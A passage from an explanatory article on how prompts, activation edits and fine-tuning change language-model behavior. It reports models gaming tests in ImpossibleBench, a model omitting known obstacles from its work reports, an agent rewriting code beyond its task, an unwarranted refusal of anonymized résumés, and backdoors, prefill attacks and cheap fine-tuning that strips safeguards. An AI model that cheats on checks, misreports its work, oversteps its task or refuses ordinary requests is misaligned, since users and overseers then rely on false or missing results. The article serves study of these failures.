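d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε)

u = d / ‖d‖

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the second line scales the direction to length 1. The neutral value b is halfway between the two groups' positions along u:

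b = ½ · (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

When the model reads a résumé, the program moves each activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) · u

For example, let r₊ = (5, 2), r₋ = (1, 2) and σ = (1, 1). Then u is (1, 0) and b is 3. The edit changes activations of (4.5, 7) and (1.5, 7) to (3, 7), erasing their difference along the group direction and leaving the other coordinate unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit for both race and gender, at every token and in every layer.

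They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero had made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers. In the example, zero lies outside the range between the two groups, so later layers would receive an activation unlike those in either group.

The edit requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers tested it only on four open models. The anti-bias instructions stayed in the prompt. In the table, a negative race gap favors White candidates, and the last column is the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

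| Model | Race gap, simple prompt | Meta's details | Meta's details and the edit | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The edit also worked in situations quite unlike the synthetic texts that supplied the directions. With General Motors' culture description and the quota, average race gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points fell below 1 point. In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college or a mostly White university. Mistral favored candidates from the Black colleges by 7.6 points before the edit and candidates from the mostly White universities by 1 point after it.

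Karvonen and Marks report that the edit always brought bias below 2.5 points, but this is true only of averages over the four instructions. With single instructions, gaps of up to 5.4 points remained, and some averages are small because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

MMLU also doesn't measure some of the edit's side effects. With Meta's details, the edit raised Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate from 54 to 67 percent and lowered Mistral's from 40 to 33. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias. But under the shortest instruction, Gemma-3 12B interviewed 43 percent of White candidates and 56 percent of Black candidates before the edit, and 72 and 73 percent after it. Closing the gap would not by itself have raised both rates so much, so the edit also made this model more lenient.

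### The missing run without an instruction

Karvonen and Marks did not report a run without an anti-bias instruction in any setting. Their results show that the instructions didn't eliminate bias in the realistic setting, but not whether they had any effect. Mistral's gap was 12 points with the instructions, and it might have been larger, smaller or the same without them.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) provides an indirect comparison. Gao, Jiang and Yan gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications for real job postings, without any anti-bias instruction. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favored White names by 2.1 points. The models from 2024 onward either showed no significant race gap or favored Black names by up to 3 points. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.4 points, compared with 8.4 when Karvonen and Marks tested it with Meta's details and an instruction against bias.

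The instructions may therefore have contributed to the bias, perhaps by drawing attention to race, much as banning a word can make that word more probable. However, Gao and colleagues named the employer without describing its culture, and they set no quota. Either difference could also explain their smaller gaps.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 résumés to a standard Japanese format, gave each one 12 male and 12 female names, and had five models rate the candidates from 1 to 10. Without an instruction about gender, female names scored 0.16 points higher. With an instruction to disregard names and gender completely, and not even to infer gender from a name, the difference was 0.14.

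The reduction was not statistically significant, but the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Hoffstedde and colleagues' statistical model is compatible with a reduction of up to 0.07 points, or about two-fifths of the original difference. The gap narrowed in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 but widened in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction.

When a program removed the names, the difference almost disappeared, as expected, because the male and female versions of each prompt became identical. Removing names is still the more dependable remedy for an employer whose résumés contain no other sign of gender. However, GPT-4o unexpectedly refused 42 percent of requests in which a privacy marker replaced the name.

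Results were similarly discouraging for older models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo separately tested two changes to the prompt. One added a line that stated the company's commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion and told the model to evaluate candidates fairly. The other asked the model for reasons. Neither change consistently reduced gender bias, and asking for reasons made the models hire fewer people overall.

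Their bias score is a poor measure of whether a prompt helped, though. It averages 1 − p over pairs of genders, where p is the p-value of a test for a difference between them. With thousands of answers, p can be near zero for both a large gap and one half its size, so a prompt could halve the bias and barely change the score. The line about diversity is also ambiguous, because a model could take it as a request to favor women.

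Describing the model as fair doesn't reliably reduce bias either. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each with male and female versions. The prompt described the model as either a regular recruiter with no anti-bias training or a senior expert with fairness training and standardized methods. Every model gave men higher average estimates in both roles, by 1 to 2.8 percent. The expert role narrowed the gap in some models and widened it in others. The two roles also differ in experience, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of mentioning fairness training.

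### Long conversations

A rule can also lose force because a conversation has moved on. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) examined this in LLaMA2-7B by adding up the attention that the newest token t gives to all the tokens of the system prompt:

π(t) = sum of a(t, j) over tokens j in the system prompt

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* found that the share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped noticeably from one turn to the next. If attention were spread evenly over the text, the share would instead fall smoothly as the text grew, whoever was writing. A 100-token system prompt would receive 10 percent of the attention when the text is 1,000 tokens long and 5 percent at 2,000 tokens.

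Dilution by length alone therefore can't explain the drop. The change of turn also seems to matter, perhaps because the model attends to the newest message as the one it must answer. According to the study, falling attention and weaker compliance occur together, which doesn't prove that one causes the other. A small amount of attention can also be enough for the model to comply, if the information it carries strongly affects later layers.

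*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a typical failure in which a model follows a standing instruction in its first reply but stops following it in the second and third, while still answering each new question. The paper attributes this to standing instructions losing influence, useful text becoming a smaller part of the conversation, and earlier mistakes interfering with later replies. Its proposed remedy, which handles standing instructions separately from the rest of the conversation, improved compliance in long exchanges.

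That improvement suggests the model could still follow the rule and had mainly stopped giving it enough weight. The interference from earlier mistakes fits the selection view especially well. If a prompt works as evidence, each reply that breaks the rule is further evidence that the assistant is one that doesn't follow it, as in the earlier example about legal advice. Harmless filler should then weaken the rule much less than an equally long conversation full of violations, whereas the two should weaken it by similar amounts if dilution is the main cause.

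*Drift No More?* (2025) models the loss of context as a random process that stays within bounds, which implies that instructions don't keep fading. In an invented example, each turn removes a fifth of the existing drift and adds 2 units. Starting from zero, the drift rises to 2, then 3.6, then 4.9, and levels off at 10, where each turn removes as much as it adds. A test of only the first few turns would make the instruction seem to fade steadily. Developers need to know the level at which drift settles and whether the rule still works there.

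### Rules that conflict with the goal

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) presents programming tasks that a model can complete only by cheating. It takes existing tasks, each with a written specification and automatic tests, and alters the tests to contradict the specification, so any program that passes all the tests must violate the specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers while one test requires it to report that 7 isn't prime.

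The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often some models cheated. One version of the benchmark used short programming problems with directly contradictory tests. On it, GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of tasks under the loosest prompt, which told the model to follow the specification, pass all the tests and not modify them. It cheated on 1 percent under the strictest prompt, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to tailor the code to the tests. In o3, another OpenAI model, cheating fell from above 85 percent to 33 percent. The stricter wording did not significantly affect either model's success on the original, solvable tasks.

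The loosest prompt asks for two things that can't both be done, but that conflict doesn't fully explain the cheating. When Zhong and colleagues left out the request to pass all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 percent of the time. Much of the pressure to pass probably came from training, though the models also received feedback about failed tests and could try again.

The strict wording was less effective on larger tasks involving several files from real software projects. GPT-5 cheated on 66 percent of these tasks with a looser prompt and 54 percent with a strict one, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 55 to 50 percent. When the prompt gave models the option of flagging a flawed task for a human, which ended the attempt at once, cheating fell from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

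GPT-5's improvement suggests that a model can follow a rule more easily when it has an acceptable alternative to breaking it. If a prompt only forbids cheating, the model may have no option but to keep failing, whereas a prompt that also accepts a report of the problem gives it another way to finish. The model had no such alternative with Rana's one-word answers, because the ban removed the correct answer and there was no room to explain.

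The models also broke the prompt's instructions in different ways. In the larger tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by changing the tests, which the prompt explicitly prohibited. GPT-5 and o3 did this too, but they sometimes left the tests alone and wrote code that recognized a particular test or changed what "equal" meant in a comparison. That code complied with the ban on modifying tests but violated the broader instruction to follow the specification.

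Developers can also change the situation so that they rely less on the rule. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but made the models worse at the original tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored that performance and prevented direct tampering, but not the other ways of cheating.

The models in this study date from 2025. In 2026 results from IH-Benchmark, GPT 5.4 almost always followed simple system-prompt rules and Qwen 3 235B usually didn't. Those results don't settle how newer models would do in this study, because IH-Benchmark tests whether a model keeps a rule when a user's request conflicts with it, and a model that resists users may still break a rule to finish a task.

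### Personality on a questionnaire and in conduct

A developer who prompts a model to have a personality may want the prompt to affect what the model does as well as how it describes itself. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether it does with 12 instruction-tuned models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave the models standard personality questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. Changing its answer to match the user counted as sycophancy.

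A prompt for an agreeable persona strongly increased the models' agreeableness on the questionnaire, with a regression coefficient of 3.95. Its coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Han and colleagues conclude that persona prompts change how models describe themselves and have little or inconsistent effect on their behavior.

This result fits the restraint view, in which the prompt changes the surface and leaves the underlying behavior alone, but the support may be weaker than it looks because the persona prompt didn't tell the model to give in to users. Han and colleagues expected agreeableness to increase sycophancy because the two go together in people. A model could instead play an agreeable character who politely keeps its opinion, so the result may mean only that human traits are a poor guide to which behaviors a prompt will change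 together.

Even without a persona, questionnaire traits were only weakly connected to task behavior. About 24 percent of the associations were significant, and only 52 percent of those had the direction found in people, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. For Qwen3 235B, however, 82 percent of associations had the human direction. Questionnaire answers may therefore predict behavior better in some large models, but this doesn't show that a persona prompt would control their behavior better.

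The practical lesson for developers is to test the behavior that matters. In this experiment, asking the model about its personality would have made the prompt look successful. In the hiring experiments, reading the model's reasons would have been just as misleading. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of models that made biased decisions for mentions of race or gender and found none, including for 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision when the name changed.

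### Surviving tendency, competing text or misread rule

A model may break a prompted rule for at least three reasons. It may have misread the rule, something else in the prompt may have outweighed it, or a tendency from training may have persisted despite it. These causes can occur together, but each needs a different fix and leaves different evidence.

Misreading the rule can't be the whole explanation for the race gaps, because clearer wording did not reliably reduce them. One of the anti-bias instructions is easy to misread, since a model told to look for filters that exclude protected groups could respond by going easier on their members. With Meta's details, this instruction produced Mistral's largest race gap, 14.9 points, but the gap was still 13.0 points with the longest instruction, which plainly rejects favoring anyone by race. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the instruction that was easiest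 to misread gave the smallest gap.

Competing text better explains the difference between the simple and realistic hiring prompts, because the rule stayed the same and only the text around it changed. On the selection view, a company's description could be evidence about what kind of recruiter the model should imitate. If so, removing the competing text should restore the rule's effect, as the simple prompt appears to do. But the simple prompt also made the models accept more candidates, which leaves less room for bias to appear.

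Among the hiring studies, Hoffstedde and colleagues provide the best evidence that a tendency can survive an instruction against it, because the preference for female names was almost as large with the instruction as without it. In ImpossibleBench, the high rate of cheating without any request to pass the tests also suggests that the tendency comes from training. In both cases, a learned tendency seems to keep affecting decisions despite a rule against it. But the strict prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the short problems, so a tendency that persists under one instruction can largely disappear under another.

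When Karvonen and Marks neutralized the race and gender directions, the race gap nearly vanished, even though the instruction and the company's details stayed in the prompt. The model must have been using information along those directions despite the instruction to ignore it, which its behavior alone couldn't show. The edit doesn't show whether the preference came from training, the company's description or the instruction itself.

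To find out, a researcher could run the same résumés with and without the instruction, the company's details, and the edit, in every combination, while adjusting the quota to keep interview rates equal. If the edit removes a 12-point gap whether or not the instruction is present, the instruction did not limit the model's use of race. If the edit removes 24 points without the instruction and 12 with it, the instruction halved that use.

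## What remains when the prompt is removed, compared with fine-tuning

Because a prompt leaves an ordinary model's weights unchanged, its effect ends when a developer deletes it and starts a new conversation. If the developer deletes it but continues the same conversation, the replies the model wrote under it remain in the text and can still influence later ones. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) reports that models perform better with informative instructions but lose the improvement when the instructions are removed.

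The effects of fine-tuning last because it changes the weights, but they can appear outside the contexts the trainer intended. At OpenAI, a reward meant for one system prompt gave models a habit that also appeared without that prompt, and the company then wrote another prompt to suppress it.

### How OpenAI's models came to write about goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality.

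The Nerdy personality was a system prompt that described a playful, nerdy mentor and included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts that OpenAI published contain nothing about creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

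The prompt alone didn't cause this. During reinforcement learning, training in which a model produces outputs and a score determines which become more likely, OpenAI had used one score to encourage the Nerdy style. The company compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin." In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, outputs with either word received higher Nerdy scores.

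OpenAI applied that score only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions rose in samples with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. To use invented numbers, if training quadrupled the rate with the prompt from 100 to 400 mentions per 10,000 responses, the rate without it might have risen from 1 to 4 per 10,000.

For a rare word, multiplying the probability by four is almost the same as adding a constant to its log-odds. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, such a constant is part of the prior, which applies whatever the prompt contains. The reward seems to have made goblins more likely in general, while the Nerdy prompt continued to multiply that likelihood. This fits the selection view well, though OpenAI reports no comparison run without the reward, so other parts of training may have contributed.

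One of those other parts is a feedback loop that OpenAI describes. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, so a habit rewarded in one stage can become an example to imitate in the next. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were justified.

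In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

### A ban in Codex and a command that removes it

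OpenAI's employees immediately noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins when they tested it in Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI added an instruction against it. The instruction appears twice in the published prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. It bans mentions of goblins, five other named creatures, and animals in general unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

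OpenAI also published a command for users who want the model to mention goblins again. It deletes every line containing the word "goblins" from Codex's stored copy of the instructions for GPT-5.5, then starts Codex with the remaining instructions. The command doesn't change the weights. OpenAI evidently expects the habit to return, as all three views predict.

OpenAI gives no figure for how well the instruction worked. PC Gamer relays one user's complaint that the goblins and gremlins continued after the update, which is too little evidence to judge by. Anyone could test the instruction by running the same coding tasks with and without those lines and counting mentions of the creatures. The ban might not reduce them, because it also puts the word "goblins" into every prompt, and in Rana's experiment naming an unlikely word sometimes made it more likely.

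Even a ban that worked perfectly would apply only in Codex, because a program that supplies its own prompt doesn't include Codex's instructions. Gizmodo describes chat logs from a Google employee, Barron Roth, who ran agents on GPT-5.5 through a different program, OpenClaw. At least one agent had written "goblin" several times in one day, apparently where a person would write something like "thingy".

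In November 2026 OpenAI used a similar remedy for a more serious fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, a model might deliver a result without mentioning that a file it needed was missing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

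That is more than the company reported about the goblins, but the improvement still comes from the model and the instructions together. A developer who uses GPT-6.2 with a different prompt can't count on it. Losing the instruction also has worse consequences here, because a stray goblin is easy to see and ignore, but a user who isn't told about a missing file may rely on unfinished work.

At least one study has carefully measured how a single instruction affects coding agents. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Wu (2026) built 40 programming projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Wu had two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, extend each project. In half of the runs, the user's own instructions included an extra sentence telling the agent to prioritize the existing code.

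The sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. Without it, Claude Code noted in 79 of 80 runs that the outdated file disagreed with the code, yet obeyed the file anyway. In a quarter of its 80 runs, Codex CLI went further and changed code that was already there to fit the file, and 17 of those 20 runs ended with failures in the project's own tests. With the sentence, Codex CLI stopped rewriting the code and every test passed.

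Wu attributes the original behavior to training. Models learn to rank tool output below instructions, and the file reaches the model as an instruction while the code reaches it as tool output. If that's right, the added sentence almost reversed the agents' choices without changing the learned ranking, and it worked because the ranking favors instructions, including that sentence. A large change in behavior from a prompt can therefore depend on a learned tendency that the prompt leaves in place.

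### Training a prompt into the weights

Fine-tuning a model on the text of an instruction is a poor way to make the instruction's effect last. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) explains that fine-tuning on a prompt shifts the model's expectations about text in general toward text like the prompt. Prompting instead has the model predict what would come after that text. A model fine-tuned on the sentence "do not give legal advice" becomes more likely to write that sentence, but it may give as much legal advice as before.

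The paper's solution is context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to match its own outputs with the prompt. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution q is from another, p:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over answers y of p(y) · log[p(y) / q(y)]

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Let θ be the original weights, s the instruction and x a query. Training starts from a copy of the weights, θ′, and adjusts the copy to minimize

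L(θ′) = KL( p_θ(y | s, x) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) )

averaged over many queries. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), which aims to make this kind of internalization instant, starts from the same objective. The original model with the instruction serves as the teacher, and the copy without it is the student.

Suppose that, when a user asks a legal question, the teacher declines with probability 0.9 and gives advice with probability 0.1, while the student declines with probability 0.2 and gives advice with probability 0.8. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

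0.9 · log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15

Training lowers this number by making the student decline more often, and the number reaches zero when the student also declines 90 percent of the time. The student then behaves as if the instruction were in its prompt, at least on queries like those in training. Training makes one lasting change to the weights that applies to every text, unlike the implicit weight updates discussed earlier, which differ from token to token.

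In *Learning by Distilling Context*, the teacher follows an instruction and writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and the student learns to give the answer directly. The student can also learn from worked examples given to the teacher. On SPIDER, a test of turning questions into database queries, distillation from examples did 9 percent better than ordinary training on them. Repeating the process let a model learn from more examples than would fit in a prompt, and later instructions could overwrite earlier ones.

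*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) changes two things. The student writes the answer itself, without the instruction, and training compares the two models' next-token probabilities at each point in that answer. It also reverses the order of the divergence:

KL( p_θ′(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_teacher(· | s, x, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the part of the answer written so far. The order matters for bans. If the teacher gives a forbidden answer with probability 0.001 and the student gives it with probability 0.1, the original divergence is about 0.10 and the reversed one about 0.37. The original mainly penalizes a student for missing what the teacher would write, and the reversed version mainly penalizes it for writing what the teacher wouldn't.

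When the student writes the answers used in training, the training also covers the student's own mistakes. If the student has begun to give legal advice, the teacher's probabilities at that point show how a model given the instruction would continue, perhaps by stopping and referring the user to a lawyer. Training only on the teacher's answers may rarely cover such a situation.

Neither version of the objective constrains how the student behaves if someone puts the instruction back, because training only compares the student without the instruction to the teacher with it. A model trained to be brief might become curt when a prompt also asks for brevity. *When Context Returns* (2026) addresses this problem for on-policy distillation, using system prompts that an automatic method optimized for each model.

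Distillation also covers only the kinds of queries used in training. Skianis and Likas's trained correction, for instance, worked much less well when the questions were reworded. A developer who distills "do not give legal advice" from plain legal questions has no guarantee that the model will comply when a legal question comes up halfway through a conversation about renting a flat, even if the original instruction would have covered it.

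### Instructions that limit what training teaches

Context distillation preserves a prompted behavior after the prompt is removed, whereas inoculation prompting uses an instruction during training to keep an unwanted trait from persisting once the instruction is removed. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short math problems with altered answers, then tested it on ordinary requests without the instruction.

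| Language of the training answers | Instruction during training | Answers afterward, without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, all in capitals | None | Spanish, in capitals |
| Spanish, all in capitals | "You always speak in Spanish" | English, often in capitals |
| Spanish, all in capitals | "You always capitalize your responses" | Spanish, almost never in capitals |
| Half Spanish, half French | None | About 60% Spanish, 40% French |
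| Half Spanish, half French | "You always speak in Spanish", on the Spanish half only | French |

In the second row, the model was trained only on Spanish answers but answered in English afterward. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the instruction, which they say makes the Spanish unsurprising. Training reduces the loss −log p(y) for the next token y, and the gradient on that token's logit has magnitude 1 − p(y). If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01, the magnitude is 0.99. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.95, the magnitude is only 0.05, and the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish.

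Two further experiments support this explanation and indicate that a prompt's effect depends on what it means to the model. When the unwanted trait came from training on insecure code, a prompt that described the flawed code worked as an inoculation, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention flaws had no effect. In the other experiment, the researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an invented association between names and styles, in which an assistant called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob answers in Spanish. A prompt that relied on this association worked only after this training.

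Inoculation is most useful against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, becomes broadly hostile or deceptive. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broader misalignment from datasets of insecure code, cheating on tasks, and even harmless but odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behavior. Earlier researchers had found that training on insecure code causes less misalignment when the user requests the code for teaching, and Tan and colleagues argue that such a request is a kind of inoculation.

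It can also block a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure programs, whose prompts contained a trigger, with 6,000 secure ones. An instruction describing the assistant as evil only when it sees "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger, even though the instruction didn't name the trigger or identify the bad examples. Calling the assistant evil without mentioning a trigger worked much less well.

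Another 2025 paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketches a mathematical model of the effect. It treats a trait as a quantity that depends on the model and the context, and it allows for training's effect to carry over only partly to contexts without the instruction. In a simplified version,

change without the instruction = k · (R − T_s)

where R is the level of the trait that training rewards, T_s is the level the model already shows with the instruction, and k is the share that carries over. If k = 1, training has the same effect whether or not the instruction is present.

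Suppose a model shows a bad trait 5 percent of the time by default and 90 percent of the time with the instruction, and the training examples always show it. Inoculated training adds at most the remaining 10 points, so the trait rises to at most 15 percent instead of 100. Suppose the examples also always show a good trait, which the model starts out showing 20 percent of the time with or without the instruction. Training then adds 80 points to the good trait if k = 1, but only 40 if k = 0.5.

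A low k therefore means losing some of the good trait. This is presumably why the paper recommends simple instructions, which are less likely to tie what the model learns to one unusual context. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the instruction about Spanish also weakened GPT-4.1's learning to write in capitals, but it didn't have this effect in Qwen2.5-7B.

Under this model, inoculation could work in two ways. If T_s is close to R, there is little to learn and the trait stays close to its old level everywhere. If k is low, the language model learns the trait but shows it mainly when a prompt brings it out. Tan and colleagues found signs of the second. Various system prompts, including "You write insecure code", still brought out broad misalignment in the inoculated models, though that prompt had not appeared in training and doesn't ask for anything hostile. They call this result mysterious.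 If the trait doesn't appear in a test without a prompt, a developer still can't conclude that it is gone.

Anthropic has since applied the idea to reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat and became more deceptive and destructive in unrelated tests. When the researchers stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent.

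Tan and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt has to describe the behavior it is meant to contain, which may explain why OpenAI's goblins spread. OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins only under the Nerdy prompt, which asked for playfulness, but the published parts of that prompt never mentioned creatures. Goblins were presumably still uncommon under it, so the reward could make them much more common. A training prompt that told the model to talk about goblins constantly might have limited their spread, though OpenAI doesn't report trying it.

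### How far fine-tuning generalizes

Fine-tuning can do things that a prompt can't. It taught Petrov and colleagues' small model to reverse a sorting order that no prefix could change. But a model can often infer more from the same information when it is in the prompt. For example, a model with the invented fact "frims are larger than glorps" in its prompt can easily answer whether glorps are smaller than frims. A model fine-tuned on that sentence may be unable to, because it has only learned to continue text that mentions frims first.

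Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using made-up facts that could not have appeared in the models' earlier training. Models generally handled reversals and simple deductions more flexibly when the information was in the prompt than when they were fine-tuned on it. However, fine-tuning did produce some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

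They improved generalization by having the model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt, then adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Like context distillation, this method trains the weights on what the model can work out from a prompt, not just on the prompt's own words.

Facts and habits seem to generalize differently, however. Fine-tuning on a fact can fail to carry over to a simple rewording of it, while fine-tuning on insecure code can change how a model talks about people, and rewarding nerdy prose can make a coding agent mention goblins. So the effects of fine-tuning aren't uniformly broader or narrower than those of prompting. Someone who trains a rule into a model has to check whether the model fails to apply it where it should and whether the training changed anything else.

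### Trained character under pressure

A trained tendency might still be harder to dislodge than a prompted one. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training three open models, each with at most 8 billion weights, to take on 11 characters, such as humorous, deeply caring and malevolent. The training data included answers from a teacher model whose prompt described the character, and text in which the models reflected on their own character.

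The trained characters held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters created with system prompts or activation steering, and their answers were more coherent. Scores on common tests of ability hardly changed.

The simplest form of the selection view doesn't predict this advantage. In the earlier example about legal advice, an instruction multiplied the odds by 1,000 and a contrary conversation divided them by 100. If training rather than the instruction had supplied the factor of 1,000, the result would be the same.

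Training may have added more than the prompts did. Or the contrary message may cancel the system prompt instead of competing with it. "Stop playing a role" tells a model to disregard an earlier instruction, and a trained character has no earlier instruction to disregard. If the first explanation is right, a ban in a stronger prompt could work as well as a trained one. If the second is right, any prompted rule is vulnerable to a kind of attack that a trained rule largely avoids.

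Resistance is an advantage only when the developer wants the character. The same method also produced the malevolent character, and a user who encountered that character would have more trouble talking the model out of it.

### Shallow and reversible fine-tuning

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is the most familiar attempt to change a tendency through the weights. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that this training changes a model's probabilities mainly in the first few tokens of its answer. If an attacker supplies a cooperative opening such as "Sure, here is", the model often continues as it would have before the training.

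The effects of fine-tuning can also be cheap to undo. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards somewhat. These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not hold for current models.

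In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied how fine-tuning changes the internals of small models. Fine-tuning rarely removed an ability that a model already had. It usually added a small change on top, which they call a wrapper, and the old ability came back after a few steps of further training. Fine-tuning thus usually restrained these models' existing abilities without removing them, which is how proponents of the restraint view describe prompting.

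Changing the weights therefore doesn't guarantee a deep change, but it does make the change harder to reverse exactly. The Codex command completely restores the behavior GPT-5.5 has without the goblin ban, because it only deletes some text. A developer who regrets fine-tuning a model and has no saved copy of the old weights has to train it in the opposite direction. This produces a third set of weights, which may match the original on every prompt the developer tries but differ on others.
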